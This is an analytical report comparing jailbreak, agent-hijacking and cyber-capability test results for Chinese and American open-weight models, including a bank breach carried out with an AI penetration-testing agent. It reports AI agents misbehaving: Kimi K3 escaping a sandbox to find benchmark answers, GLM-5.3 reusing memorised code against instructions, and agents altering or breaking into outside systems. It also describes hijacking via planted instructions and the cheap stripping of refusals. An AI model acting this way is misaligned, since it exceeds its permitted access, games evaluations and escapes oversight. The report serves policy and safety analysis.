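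CAISI didn't test DeepSeek's own service, so its results don't show how well any filters there would work. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI warned that tests through a developer's service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. But CAISI's approach suits the question of restricting open weights, because downloaded weights come without those filters.

The set-up makes the comparison with closed models harder to interpret. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the safeguards of closed American models with their developers' filters on, and those of Chinese models without any filters. If it did the same in 2025, some of the advantage of GPT-5 and Opus 4 came from those filters rather than the models' training. A company hosting DeepSeek could add its own filters, as Hartford recommends. He suggests using a second model to screen both prompts and answers.

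**Private tests and weak tools**

Hartford objects that outsiders can't reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks. Secrecy keeps developers from training for the tests, but it leaves readers relying on an office that reports to Lutnick. An outside laboratory with confidential access to the tests could check them without publishing them.

Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, concluded that CAISI had underrated DeepSeek. They found that CAISI's scores for DeepSeek on two knowledge tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, were close to the company's own, but that CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, were far too low. They blamed the harness, the software that lets a model open files, run commands and submit its work, because a poor harness can give a low score to a model that programs well.

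According to Daily Security Review, CAISI's report attributes such differences to the tools, token limits, agent set-up and chance. In 2026, CAISI acknowledged that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Its set-up may have lowered the American models' scores too, though not necessarily by the same amount. If it lowered DeepSeek's more, V3.1's real lead over gpt-oss on this test was larger than the reported 12 points, and DeepSeek was an even more attractive substitute.

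Lambert and Brand also questioned CAISI's chart of total downloads, which put OpenAI first. Most of OpenAI's downloads were of GPT-2, a 2019 model that few people would now choose for serious work. The error doesn't affect the security results, but it made American open-weight models look more popular than they were.

**One Chinese company**

Displaced users might also turn to Chinese developers other than DeepSeek. *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a Cisco study from November 2025, tested eight open-weight models, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek V3.1 and the smaller gpt-oss model. In July 2026, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. R1-0528's 94% result is therefore a poor guide to how a newer model from another Chinese company would behave.

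## Other safety tests of Chinese and American models

CAISI's 94% jailbreak figure is for a DeepSeek model from May 2025. A company that gave up gpt-oss in late 2026 would more likely choose Kimi, GLM, Qwen or a DeepSeek model several versions newer. Testers have since examined some of these models, but mostly compared them with closed American services such as Claude. Measuring the risk of replacing one open model with another requires testing open models from both countries against the same attacks. Few testers have done this, and their results are much less favourable to American models than CAISI's headline figure.

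### Llama 3.1 beside DeepSeek R1

Researchers from Cisco, Robust Intelligence (an AI security firm Cisco had bought) and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 soon after its release in January 2025. They ran an automatic jailbreaking program on six models, using 50 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of hundreds of harmful requests in seven categories. R1 blocked none of the 50. The attacks succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's closed o1 model, the lowest rate, and 36% to 96% of the time against the other four, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*.

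Llama 3.1 405B, the only American open-weight model in the test, had a 96% failure rate. It blocked two of the 50 prompts, while R1 blocked none. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, since a model with a true failure rate of 96% would fail all 50 prompts about one time in eight.

This comparison offers very little support for the case against restrictions. R1's attack success rate was only 1.04 times Llama's, far below the break-even factor of 1.48 in the first worked example. If the two models' answers were equally useful to an attacker, restrictions would reduce total harm in that example by about 22%.

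The closed American models differed far more from one another than Llama did from R1. Cisco measured a rate of 86% for GPT-4o, more than three times the rate for o1, although OpenAI made both.

HarmBench is a rough measure of danger because an attack success rate counts copyright violations and chemical weapons equally. Cisco also sells products that protect AI systems, so it gains when customers think models are unsafe, but that gave it as much reason to criticise Llama as DeepSeek.

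### Whether reasoning training was to blame

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have damaged R1's safeguards. One of those methods was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. DeepSeek used it to make R1 a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

Cisco's own scores fit this explanation badly. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to make o1 a reasoning model, yet o1 resisted best. Llama 3.1, an ordinary chat model, did almost as badly as R1.

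*Weakest Link in the Chain* (June 2025) tested the idea more directly by comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same family. Some of the differences in attack success rate are below, in percentage points. A plus sign means the reasoning model was easier to attack.

| Type of attack | DeepSeek | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard automated jailbreak | +47.4 | +42.3 | – |
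| Requests for malware | −25.3 | −26.9 | – |
| Attacks through web pages | −37.2 | – | −48.9 |
| Hidden codes for computer terminals | −4.0 | +6.7 | +8.6 |

Reasoning training made DeepSeek's and Qwen's models far easier to break with one jailbreak but much less willing to write malware. Its effect on safeguards evidently varies by test, so running only one of these two would have led to the wrong conclusion about both companies.

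Models from the same company also differ widely. Two DeepSeek models can be 47 points apart on the same attack, so a single figure for DeepSeek, let alone for China, means little. Nvidia made the Llama family's reasoning model, Llama-Nemotron, by training Llama further. It resisted another kind of jailbreak that defeated the DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models, and *Weakest Link in the Chain* takes this as a sign that it had some defence the others lacked. A company that adapts a model can therefore change how well the model resists attack, whichever country the original came from.

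### Tests of open models from several countries

Cisco's November 2025 study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, comes closest to a direct answer because all eight models it tested have public weights. Three were Chinese: Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.1 and a smaller model from Z.ai. Attacks spanning several turns of conversation succeeded least often against Google's Gemma 3, an American model (about 26% of the time), and most often against Mistral Large 2, a French one (about 93%). The Chinese models fell in between.

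Cisco grouped Llama 3.3 with Qwen3 as models whose developers had concentrated on capability, and found both more vulnerable to long conversations. It described Gemma 3's developer as caring more about safety. But the Gemma model it tested had only about a billion parameters, and a model that small is unlikely to be much use to an attacker even if it complies. Its score may be a poor guide to the safety of Google's larger open models.

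Later studies have made it harder to give each country a score. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma et al., 2026) tested Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL beside three closed American models. How safe each model looked depended on the language, the choice of test, and whether the test used text or images. A French company that uses a model to read customers' photographs would learn almost nothing about its own risk from English text prompts.

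*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated an assessment that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory had begun in July 2025. In the first round, the laboratory sorted Chinese and American models into green, yellow and red zones, with yellow as an early warning. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory couldn't rule out yellow for most of them in biology and chemistry. The laboratory has as much reason to favor Chinese models as CAISI has to favor American ones, but it didn't present these risks as specific to one country. The zones depend heavily on a model's capabilities, so they are weak evidence about safeguards.

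### GLM-5.2 and the wording of a request

CAISI finished testing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, three weeks after its release. The model's behaviour depended heavily on how openly malicious a request was.

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. The 2025 evaluation used different requests, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but GLM-5.2 seems to behave very differently from R1-0528.

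The next test used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript software into a working attack. The tasks have no stated criminal purpose, and a security engineer might have good reason to do them. GLM-5.2 never refused, though each task allowed up to 300 turns. It would therefore be much less likely to refuse a criminal who hid their purpose than one who stated it.

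This explains most of an apparent conflict with the findings of SaferAI, a nonprofit that tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. The model refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks or questions in dual-use biology (work that can serve medicine or weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI campaigns on AI risk, and its director, Henry Papadatos, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities," but CAISI also recorded no refusals when it tested GLM-5.2 on practical hacking tasks.

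A model that refuses everything also blocks legitimate work, which is why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

The biology results were less reassuring. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer would count against a model even though it might hinder an attacker.

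**Hijacking**

The hijacking test matters more for a business, and none of the attacks in it hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI planted instructions with four harmful goals in the emails, calendar events and documents of a simulated office. For each combination, it used whichever of 31 public attacks had worked best on the model being tested in an earlier trial.

CAISI also ran software that invents new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models did. This result is tentative because the second test used only one harmful goal and one way of delivering the instructions, repeated five times.

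Moving from gpt-oss to GLM-5.2 might therefore not make a company's AI agents easier to hijack. The twelvefold gap from CAISI's 2025 evaluation would be a bad guide to that company's risk.

**The filters**

The American models in CAISI's safeguard and hijacking comparisons, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus, were all closed, and they were the only models with outside filters. SaferAI also compared a closed service, Opus 4.7, with open weights.

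These comparisons are useful for a company deciding whether to switch from Claude to a self-hosted Chinese model. They can't show whether GLM-5.2 is less safe than gpt-oss, which also comes without outside filters. Some of the biology gap must come from how Z.ai trained GLM-5.2, since GLM-5.2 also differed from other unfiltered Chinese models. But these results can't show how much of the gap with American models comes from filters.

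### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' testing institutes, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and four days before the planned release of its weights. They tested only hacking, and the results are preliminary. They found that K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack they set.

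K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed American models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench flaws turned into full control of the target | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | step 11 | step 17 | step 28.5 |

The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful closed models had managed six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, and nothing happened when the model set off an alarm, so real companies would usually be harder targets. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own once someone had given it a way in.

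GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, higher than the 21.4% CAISI had reported in its own assessment. A gap of two or three points between models on this test probably means very little.

The institutes switched off the closed American models' external filters for these tests to measure the models' full ability. The scores are therefore a fair comparison of hacking skill but not of safeguards. They also include no American open-weight model.

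The results still matter to the argument, because harm depends on skill as well as willingness. If neither gpt-oss nor Kimi K3 would refuse a hacking task, the more skilled model would do more harm. The skill of open models has also been rising quickly. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that their lag behind closed models had shrunk from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months. But an advocate who relies on this is arguing that Chinese models are stronger, not that their safeguards are weaker, and an attacker can download Chinese models whether or not Washington restricts American releases.

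### GLM-5.3

Z.ai itself warned that its next model could be dangerous. When it announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave early access only to selected security partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find software flaws. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly delayed a model's weights for safety reasons.

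Z.ai described three layers of protection: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights.

The delay doesn't seem to have achieved much. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's analysis, published on September 29. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

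Anthropic is far from a neutral tester, because it sells models that compete with GLM-5.3 and was campaigning for mandatory tests of open models. It also chose to compare GLM-5.3 with its own protected service, a comparison that makes any open-weight model look worst. The zero for Claude is therefore no evidence about how an American open-weight model would have done. The 64% to 100% doesn't depend on that comparison, though. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

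Testers with less at stake also found a very capable model that rarely refuses. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. The first closed model Irregular saw do this was GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

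In its September 17 assessment, the US government's CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues note. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026)). Both evaluations measured the model's abilities, and neither shows that its safeguards are worse than those of American open-weight models.

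Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answer, even though Irregular had told it not to. This should concern ordinary users, because a company that lets an agent work on its systems needs the agent to stay within such limits even when nobody is attacking it. Jailbreak and hijacking tests would not reveal this problem.

Memorised code also inflates some hacking scores. In a separate test that allowed models to use it, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5. Part of that score may reflect code the model had already seen. Irregular has also observed closed models using memorised code, so Fable 5's score may have benefited too.

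### Country, developer, date or openness

Once the closed services are left out, very little remains. These results compare a Chinese open-weight model with one from another country under the same attacks:

| Test | Chinese models | Other open-weight models | Which resisted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and University of Pennsylvania, early 2025, jailbreaks | R1: 100% success | Llama 3.1 405B: 96% | almost equal |
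| CAISI, September 2025, jailbreaks | R1-0528: 94% | gpt-oss: less than half | gpt-oss, clearly |
| CAISI, September 2025, hijacking | all three DeepSeek models | gpt-oss | gpt-oss, or equal to the best DeepSeek model |
| Cisco, November 2025, long conversations | Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Z.ai's model: between the other two | Gemma 3: 26%; Mistral Large 2: 93% | Gemma 3, then the Chinese models, then Mistral |

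How well a model resists jailbreaking doesn't closely follow its country of origin. Meta's model was about as easy to jailbreak as DeepSeek's, and Mistral's was easier than any of the three Chinese models in Cisco's second test. But country has some relevance, because the two models that stood out for resisting attack came from OpenAI and Google. Developers also face different pressures. Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, whom The Next Web cites. The Next Web also notes that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Chinese labs that train their models to refuse hacking requests mostly do so by choice, as American labs do for now.

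These tests don't show Chinese models getting steadily safer, so newer releases can't be assumed to be safer. GLM-5.2 was much better at refusing openly malicious requests than DeepSeek's models had been a year earlier. But DeepSeek V3.1 did worse on security than the older R1-0528, and simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time, two months after GLM-5.2 had seemed fairly robust. Different testers examined those two GLM models, so it isn't certain that Z.ai's safeguards got worse.

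Openness accounts for much of the contrast in the 2026 headlines, because developers can surround a closed model with filters that they can't enforce on a downloaded one. But gpt-oss resisted CAISI's jailbreak much better than DeepSeek's equally open models did, so openness doesn't explain all of the contrast. Closed models can also be jailbroken. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

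The best predictor seems to be how much effort the developer put into safety training for that particular model. This fits the gap between Llama and gpt-oss, the gap between Gemma and Mistral, and GLM-5.2 answering fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models. Effort is a less useful predictor than the developer's country would be, because nobody can know before a release how much effort a developer will make.

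The claim that Chinese models have weaker safeguards is therefore true of some replacements but not others. Someone who switched from gpt-oss to R1-0528 lost a good deal of protection against simple jailbreaks, while someone who switched from Llama 3.1 to R1 lost almost none. A restriction would apply to future releases, so the most important comparison is of models such as Amazon's Ergo, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Meta's Muse Spark Open with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. CAISI could make this comparison by downloading all five models and running the tests it used on GLM-5.2, without outside filters.

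## Which safeguards still work after the weights are downloaded

Even if CAISI tested Ergo and GLM-5.3 side by side, it would be testing them as their developers released them, and anyone who downloads the weights can change them. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI warned that an open-weight model's safeguards "can be circumvented when self-hosted," however well they resist jailbreaks. It called its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it had used only prompts and hadn't tested any version with the refusals removed.

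### Why a lower refusal rate need not mean more harm

A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals but loses its developer's filters. Further training can undo the refusals without removing most of the model's knowledge and skill. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's November report, "a few thousand dollars in compute" is enough to strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model. CAISI's warning covers open-weight models in general, so it applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss as much as to Z.ai's GLM.

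The few thousand dollars it takes to alter a model might deter casual users, but only one person has to spend it, because that person can publish the altered model for everyone else to download. Eric Hartford, who criticised CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, makes such models. Hardware is often the bigger obstacle. According to Cornelißen (2026), running GLM-5.3 takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, which would require three of Nvidia's H100 chips. A small model with its refusals removed can run on a laptop, but it is much less useful to an attacker.

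CAISI's 2025 jailbreak worked far more often on DeepSeek's R1-0528 than on gpt-oss. That difference disappears if an attacker strips the refusals from both models, because both then comply with nearly everything. They still differ in skill, and gpt-oss was better at hacking. Without gpt-oss, this attacker would have been slightly worse off, even though R1-0528 was easier to jailbreak.

### Attackers and ordinary companies

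A determined attacker will therefore choose a model for its capabilities, with little regard for its refusals or country of origin.

An ordinary company has no reason to remove a model's safeguards. It usually runs the model as released, perhaps with some training on its own documents. The developer's choices therefore stay in place, and the differences in risk that testers have measured between models matter a good deal. The most serious of these risks is agent hijacking, and susceptibility to it seems to vary widely among Chinese models, judging by CAISI's results for R1-0528 and GLM-5.2.

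Some models also behave unsafely when nobody is attacking them. In August, Kimi K3 got out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and looked up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A company that gives such a model access to its systems could have a similar problem. But American models have done worse. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test, and an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). This looks like a general weakness of capable agents, so switching from an American model to a Chinese one may not increase the risk.

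Political censorship is the risk most closely tied to China. It matters more for a school's homework assistant, which will get questions about Taiwan, than for a delivery company's code-review tool, which may never get one. A host's filter for hacking requests won't detect slanted answers about history.

Companies can guard against these problems only if they know which model they are running. The House report notes that people can adapt and rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. This had happened to customers of Cursor's Composer 2.

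Unlike an attacker, a casual misuser won't retrain a model, so its refusals may well stop him. The measured differences between models therefore matter for him, as they do for a company.

### The South Korean bank breaches

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean banks and other financial companies. Moon (2026) reports in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* that regulators confirmed incidents at 16 companies, which exposed the personal information of about 100,000 people. The House committees treat the breaches as an early warning about Chinese open-weight models. CrowdStrike, an American security company, published the original findings on October 7 in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), after finding the attacker's servers and records of the attacker's AI sessions.

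The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-made agent for penetration testing, in which a security specialist tries to break into a network to find its weak points. ARTEX is software that connects to separate language models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, and anyone could download its code. Yonhap's *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Some sessions ran on GLM-5.3 or on Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI.

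Claude's role is harder to establish. The attacker used Claude Code, the Anthropic coding tool named in early headlines, with other companies' models, GLM and Grok. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes that it is unclear which model handled the remaining sessions.

Limits on American open-weight releases would not have prevented these breaches. The main model was Chinese, and Grok 4.6 seems to have been a closed service, which would stay available under such limits. The House chairmen's proposed limits on American companies' use of Chinese models would not have helped either, since CrowdStrike believes the attacker was probably in China.

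The case is weaker evidence about downloaded weights, though. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller, according to Bot Mutiny. Someone who rents a model this way can't retrain it, so the attacker presumably worked with DeepSeek's refusals in place. Those refusals may not have hindered the attacker much. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 didn't refuse hacking tasks that had no stated criminal purpose, and a penetration-testing tool presents everything it does as legitimate testing.

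In this case, an attacker who apparently had little skill used a model on someone else's servers, which was easier than stripping a model's safeguards. A host watching for such attacks might have noticed this one, so refusals and monitoring can still stop some serious crime.

Adam Meyers, whose team at CrowdStrike investigated the breaches, told Moon that AI had enabled the attacker to do "all of it." But he also blamed the companies' poor security. The attacker got in through supporting systems, such as those for loan brokers and employees, and used SQL injection, a long-known way of exploiting how a website talks to its database. Attacks like these probably don't require the strongest available model, so holding back the next American one would do little to prevent them.

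ARTEX's developer responded by making the project closed-source, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The developer will release no more public versions, but people who had already copied the code still have it, just as they would have a model's weights.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Keeping dangerous material out of a model's training data is harder to undo than training the model to refuse. The model lacks the knowledge, so an attacker would have to find the material, judge whether it was correct and pay for further training. That could be difficult for someone who wanted the model's help because they knew little about the subject.

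OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data for gpt-oss, according to the model card, the technical document it published with the weights in August 2025. To simulate an attacker, OpenAI then retrained the larger gpt-oss model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It found that the result stayed below the level its safety policy classes as "High" capability. This test is far more informative than a jailbreak test because it measures what someone could get out of the model after removing its refusals.

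In October 2026, Moonshot did something similar for hacking. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that it removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the exercises it used for reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without the cuts, on an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin gives scores for two other models:

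| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved 2.4 times as many tasks as K3 had three months earlier. Without the cuts, its score would have been 57.2 points higher than K3's. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

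One likely reason is that breaking software takes the same skills as writing it, so a developer can't remove one ability without damaging the other. Another may be that K3.1 Pro is K3 with a lot of further training, and leaving hacking material out of that training wouldn't erase anything K3 had already learned from it. Filtering might work better in biology, because a model can be an excellent programmer or office assistant without knowing how to make a virus more dangerous.

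Filtering by one company also does little to stop an attacker who can download another company's weights. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, for example, scored higher than the filtered Kimi and was the main model used in the South Korean breaches.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." This commitment is weak because it depends on what other developers release. If DeepSeek published a model that scored 95% on a cyber test, Moonshot could publish one that scored 94%. OpenAI reasoned similarly about gpt-oss. The gpt-oss model card reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained version. Comparing a model with those already available is sensible for a single release, but it lets every developer catch up with the least cautious one.

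### Testing and delay before release

A developer can also wait before publishing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Cornelißen reports that Z.ai published them on August 28, after the release date it had set. Z.ai acknowledges in the model card that the model's hacking skills developed faster than expected. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, a related test, the score with a two-hour limit rose from 29 to 105.

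Giving selected security partners early access was probably a better use of the delay than strengthening the safeguards, which anyone with the weights can remove. If a partner finds a flaw in a bank's software and the bank fixes it, that flaw stays fixed whatever happens to the model. But two weeks is very short for this, since many organisations take longer than that to install an existing update.

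Moonshot has left similar gaps without presenting them as safety delays. According to UK AISI and CAISI, it planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within eleven days of launch. For K3.1 Pro, the planned gap was about twelve days. The two institutes published their preliminary findings on K3 during the gap before its weights were due, which shows that governments can examine a Chinese model before its weights are out. But nothing obliged Moonshot to change its plans in response to the findings.

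American companies sometimes delay releases too. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was postponing gpt-oss to run more safety tests. The White House's voluntary framework gives the government up to 30 days of access, more than twice as long as any of these Chinese gaps, but it doesn't yet cover open-weight models.

A delay is most valuable if the developer might decide at the end of it not to publish. Z.ai and Moonshot both published.

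### Whether Chinese practice is converging with American practice

Two leading Chinese developers have now taken some of the steps OpenAI took in 2025. The Concordia AI researcher who called Z.ai's delay a first for a Chinese lab also thought it showed that open-weight risk management in China was "becoming more sophisticated," according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*. The Chinese government seems to be moving in the same direction. Baptista reports that its October draft export rules would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws.

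The draft appeared about a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, too late to have caused the changes in training, although the company may have expected something like it. Moonshot also had other reasons to appear responsible, including the White House's accusation in July that it was using banned Nvidia chips.

But there is a good deal of evidence against convergence. Moonshot and Z.ai made opposite decisions on the most important choice. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training, while Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws. The measures for both models also concerned hacking, and in biology, CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show no sign that Chinese developers have caught up, though the American models' outside filters make the gap look larger than it is.

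American developers also don't share a single practice that Chinese developers could converge on. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data and tested the model by retraining it. Meta released Llama 3.1 with refusals that almost never held up in Cisco's jailbreak test. A Chinese developer could match what Meta did in 2024 without doing anything new, and K3.1 Pro was arguably released more carefully than Llama 3.1.

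So the change looks real but recent, and it depends on decisions that two companies could reverse with their next models. Predicting that users displaced in 2027 will get a model with R1's safeguards relies on old evidence, but assuming they'll get one like gpt-oss would be just as rash.

### What a hosting company can add

Many companies use open-weight models through a host, which can restore much of the protection that doesn't come with the weights. The host can screen prompts and answers with a second model, watch for accounts that behave like attackers, and check who its customers are. It could do all of this as easily for a Chinese model like Kimi as for an American one like gpt-oss.

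An audit of Kimi K3 suggests that safeguards added by the company hosting a model make a difference, but it doesn't show how much. Agarwal (2026) tested the model first through Moonshot's own service, with its filter on, and then on another company's servers without a filter. The results differed so much that he considered any single score too unstable to base policy on. But the model could reason before answering only in the first test, so the filter may explain only part of the difference.

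A business's most dependable protections against hijacking limit what an agent can do. If an agent has no way to send email outside the company, a planted instruction can't make it email passwords to a stranger. If a person has to approve every payment, a hijacked agent can only propose a bad one. These limits would protect a company that switched from gpt-oss to a Chinese model, and they would have been worth having before the switch.

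Hosts can do much less about deliberate misuse. A filter covers only the customers of the host that runs it, and an attacker can look for a careless host or buy access through a reseller, as the attacker in South Korea probably did. Strict filters also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its own break-in. Hosts that compete for customers have a reason to keep their filters loose.

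A company that self-hosts a model has to provide these safeguards itself. A large bank can afford to, but a startup with five employees will probably run the model without adding any.
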